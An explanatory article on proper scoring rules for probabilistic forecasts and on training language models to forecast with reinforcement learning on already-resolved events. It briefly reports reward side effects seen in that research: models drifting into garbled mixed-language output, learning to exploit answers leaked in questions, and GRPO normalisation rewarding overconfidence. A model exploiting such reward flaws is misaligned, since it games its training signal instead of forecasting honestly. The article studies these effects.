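# Rewarding probabilistic forecasts when the outcome is known only later

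## Scoring a forecast once the outcome is known

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of an outcome that nobody yet knows, such as "This share has a 70% chance of closing higher a month from now." When the month is over, whoever pays forecasters, ranks them or trains a machine to forecast has to turn the 70% and the closing price into a reward, and it is not obvious what that reward should be. If the share rose, 70% looks reasonable, though 90% would have looked better. If it fell, the forecaster favored the wrong outcome, but the forecast could still have been correct, because events with a true chance of 70% fail to happen three times in ten.

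Proper scoring rules are formulas for scoring a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace them to meteorology in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Economists also use them to get people to report their beliefs honestly, and machine-learning researchers use them to train models.

### Scoring rules and honest reports

For a yes-or-no question the forecast is a probability p, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The question resolves when the outcome becomes known and somebody records it. A scoring rule is a formula that turns p and y into a number. Two of them recur throughout the field:

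Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = log p if y = 1, and log(1 − p) if y = 0

The Brier score is a loss, so lower is better, and its negative can be used as a reward. The log score is already a reward, and it never exceeds zero, so closer to zero is better. Among public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open scores participants with the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

Suppose now that the forecaster believes the chance is q but is free to state any p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than p = q, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. With probability q the loss is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p², so

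expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and the squared term is zero only when p = q. Differentiating the expected log score gives the same result, since its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only when p = q.

With a true chance of 0.7 the numbers come out as follows (logarithms are natural).

| Report | Brier loss if the share rises | Brier loss if it falls | Expected Brier loss | Expected absolute error | Expected log score |
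|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

Absolute error, the distance between p and y, behaves differently from the other two scores. Its expected value here is 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls as p rises, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that for any belief other than one half, the forecaster does best by reporting 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to the belief. This mistake is easy to make because minimising absolute error is the same as maximising the probability placed on what happened, which sounds like a sensible thing to reward.

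A rule that rewards a forecast only for being on the right side of 50% has a milder defect. Honest reporting is still optimal, so the rule is proper, but it is not strictly proper because a forecaster who believes 70% gets the same expected reward for stating 51%, 70% or 99%. Training a model on this reward therefore does not teach it how confident to be.

Under any strictly proper scoring rule, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalise other reports. If an event has a true chance of 5%, and one forecaster reports 0.1% while another reports 15%, the Brier score favours the first, whose expected loss exceeds the minimum by 0.002, against 0.010 for the second. The log score favours the second, with a shortfall of 0.05 against 0.15 for the first, because its penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual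 outcome approaches zero. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many outcomes, so the choice of rule has to depend on what the forecasts are for. Other strictly proper rules, such as the spherical and beta scores, distribute the penalties differently again.

Some forecasts concern ordered categories or quantities rather than yes-or-no questions. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software library, gives the ranked probability score as the usual extension for ordered categories and the continuous ranked probability score for a quantity such as a price. Both apply the Brier score to cumulative probabilities, so a near miss is penalized less than a wide one.

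### Where the rules came from

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where the scoring of forecasts had been contentious for decades. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier complained that forecasters were "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Brier's formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the modern figure. In the paper's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster unable to tell one occasion from another could have scored 0.42 at best, by stating 30% every time, and one who relied on a long-run rain frequency of 20% would have scored 0.44. Some colleagues disliked the new score. Brier attributed much of this to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment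 at how seldom anyone could forecast rain with confidence.

I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. John McCarthy gave the first clear general statement of properness in 1956, and Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy apparently introduced the term in 1968. Leonard Savage built the idea into the theory of subjective probability in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery made Savage's description of all proper scoring rules rigorous and extended it far beyond yes-or-no questions. The journal version of their paper, published in 2007, became a standard reference.

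That description can be pictured using any curve over the interval from 0 to 1 that bends upward throughout. For a report p, the height at q of the tangent drawn at p is the expected reward of someone who believes q and reports p. The curve lies above each tangent except where they touch, so reporting q gives this person the highest expected reward. Every such curve yields a strictly proper rule, and apart from technicalities every strictly proper rule comes from such a curve. The Brier reward comes from the curve −p(1 − p). At 0.7, the height of this curve is −0.21 and the height of the tangent drawn at 0.9 is −0.25, which are the expected losses in the table with the sign changed.

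### Calibration and discrimination

An average score combines two qualities that forecasters can have separately. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the shares given a 70% chance of rising should rise. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Brier's data already showed the difference. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained after only half of those that stated 80% or more, and after 7% of those below 20%. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their high probabilities were much too high.

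The Brier score splits exactly along these lines. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let group k contain a fraction w of all forecasts, let p be its stated probability and f the frequency with which its events happened, and let F be the frequency over all groups together. Then

average Brier score = sum of w(p − f)² − sum of w(f − F)² + F(1 − F).

The first sum measures miscalibration, which the forecaster wants to keep small. The second measures discrimination and lowers the loss. The last term is the uncertainty of the questions, which the forecaster cannot control. Waghmare and Ziegel split proper scores in general into the same three parts.

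In a made-up example, someone forecasts whether each of 100 shares will rise, giving 50 of them an 80% chance and the other 50 a 40% chance. In the first group 35 shares rise and in the second 15, so the frequencies are 70% and 30%, and 50% overall. Miscalibration is 0.01, because the forecasts for both groups are off by ten percentage points. Discrimination is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.25, so the average score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22. Changing the forecasts to 70% and 30% would lower the score to 0.21 without more research, but to get much lower the forecaster has to find out more about the shares. Forecasting 50% for every share would be perfectly calibrated here but useless, and would score 0.25. This is why Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim as making forecasts as concentrated as possible subject to calibration.

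Researchers who train language models often report calibration and discrimination separately. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into ten bins, find the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. They measure discrimination with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly picked event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly picked event that did not. This area depends only on the order of the forecasts, so moving every forecast halfway toward 50% would leave it unchanged.

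The uncertainty term also explains why a raw Brier score means little by itself. In the test set that Turtel and colleagues use, 28.5% of the questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who stated 28.5% every time would score 0.204. A model has to score below that before its discrimination outweighs its miscalibration. Merely beating 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast, does not show skill. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper rule that averages a separate score for each forecast gives all constant forecasts the same score, so no such rule has a fixed value that means no skill. The common remedy is to divide by the score of a reference forecast, but if the reference is the event frequency in the sample under evaluation, the result is no longer strictly proper, though the distortion fades as the sample grows.

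### Delay and noise

The share forecast is awkward to reward because the outcome comes late and is partly luck. These are separate difficulties, and solving one may not help with the other. A coin toss is all luck but resolves in a second, while an eclipse predicted for ten years from now involves a long wait and almost no luck.

A forecaster gets no reward until the month is over, and nobody can correct one who is going wrong before then. Scores are also noisy, so it takes many questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who states 90% gets a better Brier score than one who states 70% in seven months out of ten, on average. The forecaster who states 70% has an expected advantage of 0.04 per question, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.18. The expected advantage reaches twice its standard error only after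 about 84 independent questions. Against a rival who states 75%, this takes more than 1,300 questions, because halving the rival's error quadruples the number needed.

All 84 questions can run in the same month, so noise need not lengthen the wait. But the count of 84 applies only to independent questions. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so questions about 84 shares in one month provide much less information than 84 unrelated questions.

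The first of three ways to deal with the delay is to store the forecast, wait for the question to resolve, and then update the forecaster. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites FutureWorld, a training environment in which a language model gathers evidence on open questions and receives its reward after they resolve. The outcomes are real and the model cannot have seen them beforehand, but it can learn only as fast as the questions resolve.

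Training on past events removes the wait. The trainer picks a question whose answer is already on record and hides everything published after a cutoff date. Turtel and colleagues, for example, ask whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or termination of its 50% tariffs on imports from India before March 1, 2026, with a cutoff of January 15. The model reads only news from that day or earlier, and a separate system settles the answer from later articles without seeing the forecast. The model can train on thousands of such questions in quick succession. The noise is unchanged, because each event still happened only one way. Using past events also introduces a risk of leakage, where information from after the cutoff reaches the model through a misdated article or through the text its developers first trained it on.

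The remaining option is to score the forecast against a stand-in that is available sooner, such as the current price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 65 cents on the dollar gives a graded target instead of a yes or no, which also reduces noise. But a forecast of 65% then scores best even if the true chance is 70%, and more training on that price won't correct the error. Xu and colleagues call this trading variance for bias, and name thin trading, herding and participants' mistakes as sources of the bias.

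### From a reward to a trained model

Training a language model on forecast scores requires a procedure that turns the scores into changes in the model's weights. Forecasting papers usually use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant.

A language model generates text piece by piece, sampling each piece from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Given the same question twice, it may reason differently and reach different forecasts. Researchers call a model that samples its answers in this way a policy, and they call one complete answer, including the reasoning and final forecast, a rollout. GRPO samples several rollouts for the same question (Turtel and colleagues use eight), scores each final forecast against the outcome, and subtracts the group's average from each score to get that rollout's advantage. It then adjusts the model to make rollouts with a positive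 advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose four rollouts on the share question end in forecasts of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the reward is the negative Brier score.

| Final forecast | Advantage if the share rises | Advantage if it falls | Average when the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 |
| 60% | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 |
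| 70% | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 |
| 80% | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 |

The correct forecast, 70%, never gets the strongest reinforcement from a single outcome. A rise in the share rewards the 80% rollout most and a fall rewards the 50% rollout most, so the 70% rollout comes out ahead only on average over many similar questions. That average lead is small compared with the swings that any single outcome produces. A surprising outcome lowers the scores of all rollouts together, and subtracting the group average removes this shared drop, so the model is not penalised for drawing a hard question. The subtraction cannot remove the luck of which way the share went. Standard GRPO then divides each advantage by the spread of scores within the group. Turtel and colleagues omit this step to keep the training signal on the scale of the proper score.

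The reward in this set-up depends only on the final number, so every step of the reasoning shares the credit or the blame, including a misread article that happened to push the forecast in the right direction. Xu and colleagues list this weak credit assignment among the main drawbacks of outcome rewards. They add that under some training set-ups, such rewards may lead a model to fall back on base rates, stating how often events of the kind usually happen and ignoring the particulars of the case.

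## Training on events that have already resolved

A language model learns from text collected up to some date, so events that have happened since then can be used in training as if they were still in the future. Two papers from Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting models and tools for making their training data, develop this method: *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), and *Future-as-Label*, by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026).

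### From a news article to a reward

The dataset *public sample 100*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains examples of the training data. A language model uses news published by a cutoff date to write a question about something still undecided. In one example, the cutoff date is November 24, 2025, and the question is whether the European Council will adopt dedicated financial support for Ukraine for 2026 and 2027 at its meeting on December 18 and 19. The question comes with resolution criteria, which define what counts as a yes.

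The model in training receives the question, the criteria, the cutoff date as "today's date", and summaries of articles published by that date. One article is a Euronews report from November 21 about a US peace plan that had thrown the EU's proposed loan to Ukraine into doubt. The model then produces several rollouts per question (four in *Future-as-Label*). Suppose the four rollouts end with forecasts of 40%, 55%, 65% and 80%.

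A second language model, the resolver, determines what happened. Its weights stay fixed, and it can search later sources. In this case it found that the Council had agreed on December 18 to lend Ukraine €90 billion for the two years, so it recorded a yes. The resolver never sees the forecasts, so the model in training cannot raise its reward by sounding persuasive. The resolver's mistakes add noise, but the model cannot exploit them by arguing for a wrong answer.

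With the log score as the reward, the four rollouts receive −0.92, −0.60, −0.43 and −0.22. Subtracting their average of −0.54 gives advantages of −0.37, −0.06, +0.11 and +0.32, so training makes the last two rollouts more probable. The examples are also quick to produce. Lightning Rod's *How we built the number 1 AI forecaster* reports that the full training set for a later model takes a few hours to generate.

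### Keeping the answers readable

The 2025 experiment started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Turtel and colleagues collected about 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money, and generated 100,000 more. For each market question, they picked a random moment between its opening and scheduled close and gave the model only news from before that day. Every training question had resolved before the earliest test question.

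The reward was the negative Brier score, or −1 if the program could not find a probability in the answer. A negative Brier score is never above zero, so if unreadable answers had scored zero, the model would have done best by never giving a forecast. With the −1 penalty, failing to answer scores the same as being certain and wrong. In testing, the researchers were more lenient and treated a missing forecast as 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

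The Brier reward depends only on the forecast number, so a model can give a readable number without readable reasoning. Some trained models switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or produced fragments of words. The researchers added a scorer that deducted reward for out-of-place foreign text, random strings of characters, and answers without an explanation. They also limited answer length and stopped training early if it deteriorated. Dropping GRPO's division by the spread of scores reduced a drift toward forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%. The problems became less frequent but did not disappear.

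The researchers trained the model on each question only once, in date order. They argued that a model trained again on old questions after their outcomes are known overfits severely, in effect memorizing the answers.

### Accuracy, calibration and simulated bets

The published version of the paper tests on 1,265 Polymarket questions. Its best forecaster averages seven forecasts from a model trained with ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group average used in GRPO. This forecaster scored 0.190, better than much larger models. An earlier version of the paper gives a fuller comparison, with a test set of about 3,300 questions.

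| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.162 | 0.043 |
| Trained 14B model, average of seven | 0.193 | 0.042 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.197 | 0.090 |
| Untrained 14B model | 0.214 | 0.118 |

The 95% interval for the trained model's Brier score is 0.186 to 0.200. Its lead over o1, a much larger reasoning model, could easily be chance (p = 0.23), but its advantage in calibration is unlikely to be (p < 0.001). Better calibration probably also accounts for more than half of the 0.021 improvement over the untrained model, since an average calibration gap of 0.118 adds at least 0.014 to a Brier score. The market still scores much better than the trained model. Their calibration is about equal, so the model trails because it is worse at separating events that will happen from those that won't.

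The 100,000 generated questions helped surprisingly little. A single model trained on the 10,000 market questions scored 0.197, and one trained on all 110,000 scored 0.195, a difference that may be noise (p = 0.28). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) attributes the modest results of this kind of training to luck in individual outcomes.

The betting simulation converts each forecast into one trade. If the forecast is above the market price, it buys a "yes" share, which pays $1 if the event happens. If the forecast is below the price, it buys a "no" share. Each share costs one cent more than the quoted price, to allow for fees. Across all 1,265 questions, the trained model spent $433 and made a profit of $52, or about 12%. Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied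 (interval 8.0 to 15.7). On questions where the market was highly confident, its bets did no better than chance.

A forecaster less accurate than the market can still make money by betting against it. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60%, and the model forecasts 90%. The model's error is three times the market's, yet it profits on average by paying 51 cents for a share worth 60. Such a profit shows that the forecasts contain some information that the price lacks, but not that they are more accurate than the price.

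The evidence that training improved the bets is weaker. In the earlier version, which allowed bets only where the expected gain exceeded the forecaster's own calibration error, the trained model made $127 and o1 made $92. The 95% interval for the $35 difference runs from $2 to $69. The simulation also buys one share at a time, so it provides little evidence about the price a trader would have paid on a larger order.

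### Learning from generated questions alone

*Future-as-Label* drops the market questions from training and uses only generated ones. There are 5,120 of these, with cutoff dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The researchers train Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with the log score as the reward. They limit forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible reward is −6.9 rather than minus infinity. They test on 500 generated questions and 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, all with forecast dates from February 2025 onward.

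| Forecaster | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same, median of seven | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

On Metaculus questions, the Brier score fell by 27% and the calibration error by half. On the generated questions, the Brier score fell by 19%. The larger gain on Metaculus's human-written questions is reassuring, because a model that had only learned the question generator's habits should have improved more on the generated ones. The gain also does not come from averaging out random variation between rollouts, since taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model barely helped.

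However, the untrained model's score of 0.247 is hardly better than the score for answering 50% every time. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). If the 293 test questions are typical, a forecaster who always said 30% would have scored 0.21, easily beating the untrained model and matching the 235-billion-parameter one. The trained model would still be ahead, but by about 15% instead of 27%. Part of what it learned may be that most things people ask about do not happen.

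In a follow-up, *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to forecast sharp monthly rises in indexes of supply disruption. On 452 test questions, the trained model scored 0.079 and the untrained one 0.143, where lower is better. The paper also reports a score of 0.095 for always forecasting 14.9%, the frequency of such shocks in the training data. This constant forecast would have achieved three quarters of the improvement. The remaining quarter reflects skill at telling cases apart. Shocks followed in 35% of the tenth of cases that the trained model rated most likely, compared with 10% of all cases. GPT-5 scored 0.120, also worse than the constant forecast.

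### Questions with open answers

A yes-or-no question gives bad reasoning a good chance of being rewarded. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, therefore train on questions with no list of possible answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. Their model, OpenForecaster, has 8 billion parameters. It names one answer and gives a probability q that the answer is right. The reward is

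1 + 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if it is wrong.

The first 1 is a bonus for accuracy, and the rest is a version of the Brier score. Let c be the true chance that the named answer is right. The expected value of the Brier part is 2cq − q², which is highest at q = c, where it equals c². The bonus adds c on average, whatever q the model states. The model therefore does best by naming the most likely answer it can find and reporting its honest confidence in that answer.

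The bonus makes a large difference on hard questions. With the Brier part alone, a guess that has a 10% chance of being right raises the expected reward by only 0.01 over not guessing. With the bonus, it raises it by 0.11. The experiments fit this arithmetic, since a model trained on the Brier part alone answered "Unknown", with confidence near zero, in about 40% of samples, and adding the bonus cut this to about 4%. A model rewarded for accuracy alone did guess, but its stated probabilities were so poor that its Brier part fell below zero, which is the score for stating zero confidence.

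A judge has to decide whether an answer matches the recorded one, since "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same person. Chandak and colleagues use a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the judge during training and a larger one, Llama-4-Scout, in testing. The two models' verdicts matched on about 97% of answers. When the researchers checked responses to 207 questions by hand, they agreed with the judges in more than 95% of cases. If a judge wrongly rejected 5% of right answers and accepted 5% of wrong ones, answers with a 90% chance of being right would be marked correct 86% of the time, so the best confidence to state would fall slightly, from 90% to 86%.

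The test used 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets that had supplied no training questions. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. It named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, though less often than some other large models. Training only on open questions did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final training set also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

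More data helped here, unlike in the 2025 Polymarket experiment. Llama-3.1-8B kept improving in accuracy and Brier score as it trained on larger portions of the set. This may be because open-ended questions are less likely to reward lucky guesses. But this model had no earlier reinforcement learning, so it also had more to gain from any such training.

### What the method takes for granted

Filtering articles by publication date can still let later information through. Publishers revise articles under their original dates, and a search engine's ranking can reflect what later turned out to be important. Chandak and colleagues therefore avoid live search. They use stored monthly snapshots of news sites and supply only articles published at least a month before a question resolves. *Future-as-Label* relies on publishers' timestamps and discards articles with missing or ambiguous dates, but this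 would not catch an article revised under its original date.

Even when the articles are masked perfectly, a flawed question can reveal the outcome. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters on past events, describes questions whose wording presupposes the outcome and questions whose outcome became public before the recorded resolution date. In one case, a report on a race in Monaco appeared on the last day of news the forecaster could retrieve.

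The risk is greater when the question writer has already seen the answer. Chandak and colleagues generate each question from the article that reports its outcome, whereas *Future-as-Label* writes the question first and looks for the outcome later. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer, even though the instructions forbade it. A second model rewrote those passages, and a text search removed the cases it missed. Without these corrections, training made the forecaster worse, perhaps because the forecaster learned to look for the answer in the question. About 52,000 of 745,000 candidate questions remained after all the filtering. The conference version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, treats this filtering as central.

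Filtering the prompt cannot remove what the model already remembers. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that a model that remembers an outcome has little need to search or reason, so rewarding it teaches neither. *Future-as-Label* states that all its training events resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. But Chandak and colleagues note that the model, Qwen3, has no official cutoff. When they asked Qwen3 models for the date, the answers were inconsistent, most often October 2023 or June 2024. Questions from July 2024 onward are therefore probably about events after the cutoff, but this is not certain because the weights were not released until April 2025. The untrained model's poor scores on the later test questions suggest that it remembered few of those outcomes.

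*TEMPO* (2026) tries to train the model itself to ignore information from after the cutoff date. The model attaches a source date to each claim it uses, a verifier corrects implausible dates, and any claim dated after the cutoff counts as a leak. Rewards for good forecasts take full effect only when no rollout in the group leaks. This condition is strict, because if each of eight rollouts has a 10% chance of leaking, only 43% of groups meet it. A remembered outcome could still influence the forecast without appearing as a dated claim, in which case the penalty would not apply.

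The method also assumes that the questions are sound and their recorded outcomes are correct. For a similar automated pipeline, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* estimates from a hand-checked sample of 100 that 3.9% of questions should be thrown out and that the resolver gets 4.9% wrong. The intervals are wide, at 1.1% to 8.4% for the first estimate and 1.6% to 9.8% for the second. People make such mistakes too, and Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions.

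Outcomes recorded as "nothing happened" are especially suspect, because a resolver can reach them by failing to find anything. One question in *public sample 100* asks whether Nigeria would protest against or restrict US military access after American airstrikes in its northwest. The news supplied with the question included an Al Jazeera report of the strike, yet the resolver described the airstrikes as hypothetical, recorded "neither" with full confidence, and listed no sources. The answer may well be right, but the resolver's explanation gives little reason to trust it.

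Finally, what the model learns in training has to remain true when it makes later forecasts. The training questions in *Future-as-Label* span seven months, and most resolve within days or weeks. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic indicators during a boom may fail in a downturn. No scoring rule can correct for a kind of event that the training period lacked. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim left out the years before 2022 to avoid the upheaval of the pandemic, so their model never trained on the most extreme disruptions in the record. Even in the calmer period they used, the share of questions followed by a shock fell from 14.9% in training to 10.4% in testing. Chandak and colleagues found that OpenForecaster's scores declined from May to August 2025, as events moved further from its training data. The untrained models' scores also declined, and OpenForecaster kept its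 lead over the model it started from.

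## Choosing the scoring rule, and how the training algorithm can distort it

Lightning Rod's researchers rewarded their 2025 Polymarket model with the Brier score and the *Future-as-Label* model with the log score. The two experiments cannot show which rule works better, because the model, the questions and the algorithm also changed. In theory, both rules should lead to the same forecasts after unlimited training on unlimited questions, because both are strictly proper. But real training stops after a few hundred updates, when the choice of rule may still affect the forecasts. The training algorithm can distort the forecasts more than the choice of rule does. GRPO's division by the spread of scores within a group turns a rule that rewards honest forecasts into one that rewards overconfidence.

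### How five proper rules differ

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues train one model with five strictly proper rules. The rewards for a forecast p are as follows.

| Rule | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Log | log p | log(1 − p) |
| Brier | −(1 − p)² | −p² |
| Spherical | p / √(p² + (1 − p)²) | (1 − p) / √(p² + (1 − p)²) |
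| Beta(a, b) | minus the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from p to 1 | minus the integral of t·w(t) from 0 to p |

The spherical rule rescales the pair (p, 1 − p) onto the unit circle, and the reward is the coordinate that matches the outcome. The beta rules use a weight function w(t) that is proportional to tᵃ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ and integrates to 1. For Beta(2,8) it is 72t(1 − t)⁷, and for Beta(8,8) it is 51,480t⁷(1 − t)⁷.

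Every smooth proper rule has a weight function of this kind, whether or not its formula shows one. The slope of the reward at p is (1 − p)w(p) if the event happens and −p·w(p) if it does not. With a true chance of q, the expected reward therefore changes with p at the rate

q(1 − p)w(p) − (1 − q)p·w(p) = (q − p)w(p).

Under every rule, the factor q − p pushes the forecast toward the true chance, and the factor w(p) sets how strong the push is. This weight is 2 at every forecast for the Brier score, 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score, and (p² + (1 − p)²)^(−3/2) for the spherical score. The next table gives each rule's weight at four forecasts, relative to its weight at 50%.

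| Rule | At 10% | At 25% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 8.5 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.0008 |

The log score penalizes errors most heavily near 0% and 100%. Beta(2,8) penalizes them most heavily near 12.5% and barely penalizes errors among high forecasts. Beta(8,8) penalizes mainly errors near 50%, so a model that states 10% when the true chance is 2% receives almost no penalty for the error.

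*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) introduced the beta family and explains what the weights mean in practice. Suppose someone will act on a forecast only if it exceeds some cutoff, for instance selling a share if the chance of a crash is above 10%. Acting needlessly and failing to act when needed lead to different losses. A proper scoring rule adds up the losses from such mistakes over all possible cutoffs, and w gives the importance of each cutoff. Somebody who cares about one cutoff can therefore choose a rule with most of its weight there. Buja and colleagues expect this to help most with rigid models, such as linear ones, that cannot fit well everywhere. A large language model is much more flexible, which is a reason to expect the choice of rule to make less difference.

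### One model, five rewards

For each reward, Turtel and colleagues train a separate copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. They train on 7,076 questions generated from news between July 2024 and January 2026, and test on another 965. Each copy receives 200 updates, with eight rollouts per question and the same settings throughout. They leave out GRPO's division by the spread. They also drop the penalty, used in many training runs, for drifting from the original model, because training would then have to balance forecast quality against resemblance to that model.

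In the test, each copy answers every question five times, and most of the scores below pool all 4,825 forecasts. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model writes.

| Reward in training | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error | Area under ROC curve | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
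| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five rewards improved the model. The Brier reward lowered the Brier score by 0.021 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.031). Beta(8,8) lowered it by 0.013, with an interval that only just excludes zero (0.001 to 0.026), and left most of the miscalibration in place. This is probably because its weights are small well below 50%, so the reward barely changes with the forecast there. Many of the true chances must lie in that range, since only 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes.

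The other four rules are much harder to separate. Training on a rule produced the best score on that rule only for the Brier and log scores. On the spherical score, the models trained with the log and Brier rewards both beat the one trained with the spherical reward. They also beat the Beta(2,8) model on the Beta(2,8) score. On the Beta(8,8) score, the Beta(8,8) model came last of the five. Training on a particular rule is apparently not always the best way to get good results on it.

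Even the order of the top four rewards depends on chance. If the researchers count only one answer per question, Beta(2,8) narrowly takes first place on the Brier score. They also trained the log and Brier versions three times each with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. The Brier scores ranged from 0.1638 to 0.1670 for the log-trained models and from 0.1635 to 0.1682 for the Brier-trained models. The spread between runs with the same reward is as large as the spread between the four best rewards in the main table. Averaged over the seeds, the log reward had a slightly better Brier score than the Brier reward, 0.1651 against 0.1662, which reverses their order in the table. The log reward was also still better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, though one of its runs did no better than the Brier runs. The other three rewards had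 only one run each.

Other features of the design limit the comparison. Answers under Beta(8,8) were about seven times as long as those under the spherical rule, so the models did not get equal amounts of computation. Length alone does not produce accuracy, since the weakest trained model gave the longest answers, but it could account for part of the difference between the Brier and log versions. All five rewards used the same learning rate, although their scales differ widely. The worst possible reward is about −0.5 under Beta(8,8) and −6.9 under the log score. The log score stops at −6.9 because forecasts were clipped at 0.1% and 99.9%, as in *Future-as-Label*. Clipping reduces the penalty for false certainty, so the experiment tests a milder rule than the pure log score.

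### Bias, information and noise

Models with nearly equal Brier scores may still make different kinds of mistakes. To look for such differences, Turtel and colleagues use a method from *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021). *Bias, Information, Noise* illustrates the method with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Without further information, the right forecast is 25%.

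A forecaster predicting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads should say 50% if the first toss lands heads and 0% if it lands tails. The variation in these forecasts is related to the outcome, so it counts as information. A second forecaster also sees the first toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. This forecaster says 60% or 0%, which averages 30% instead of 25%, so the forecasts are biased. A third forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first one, and says 50% or 0%. The average is correct, but the variation is unrelated to the outcome, so it is noise.

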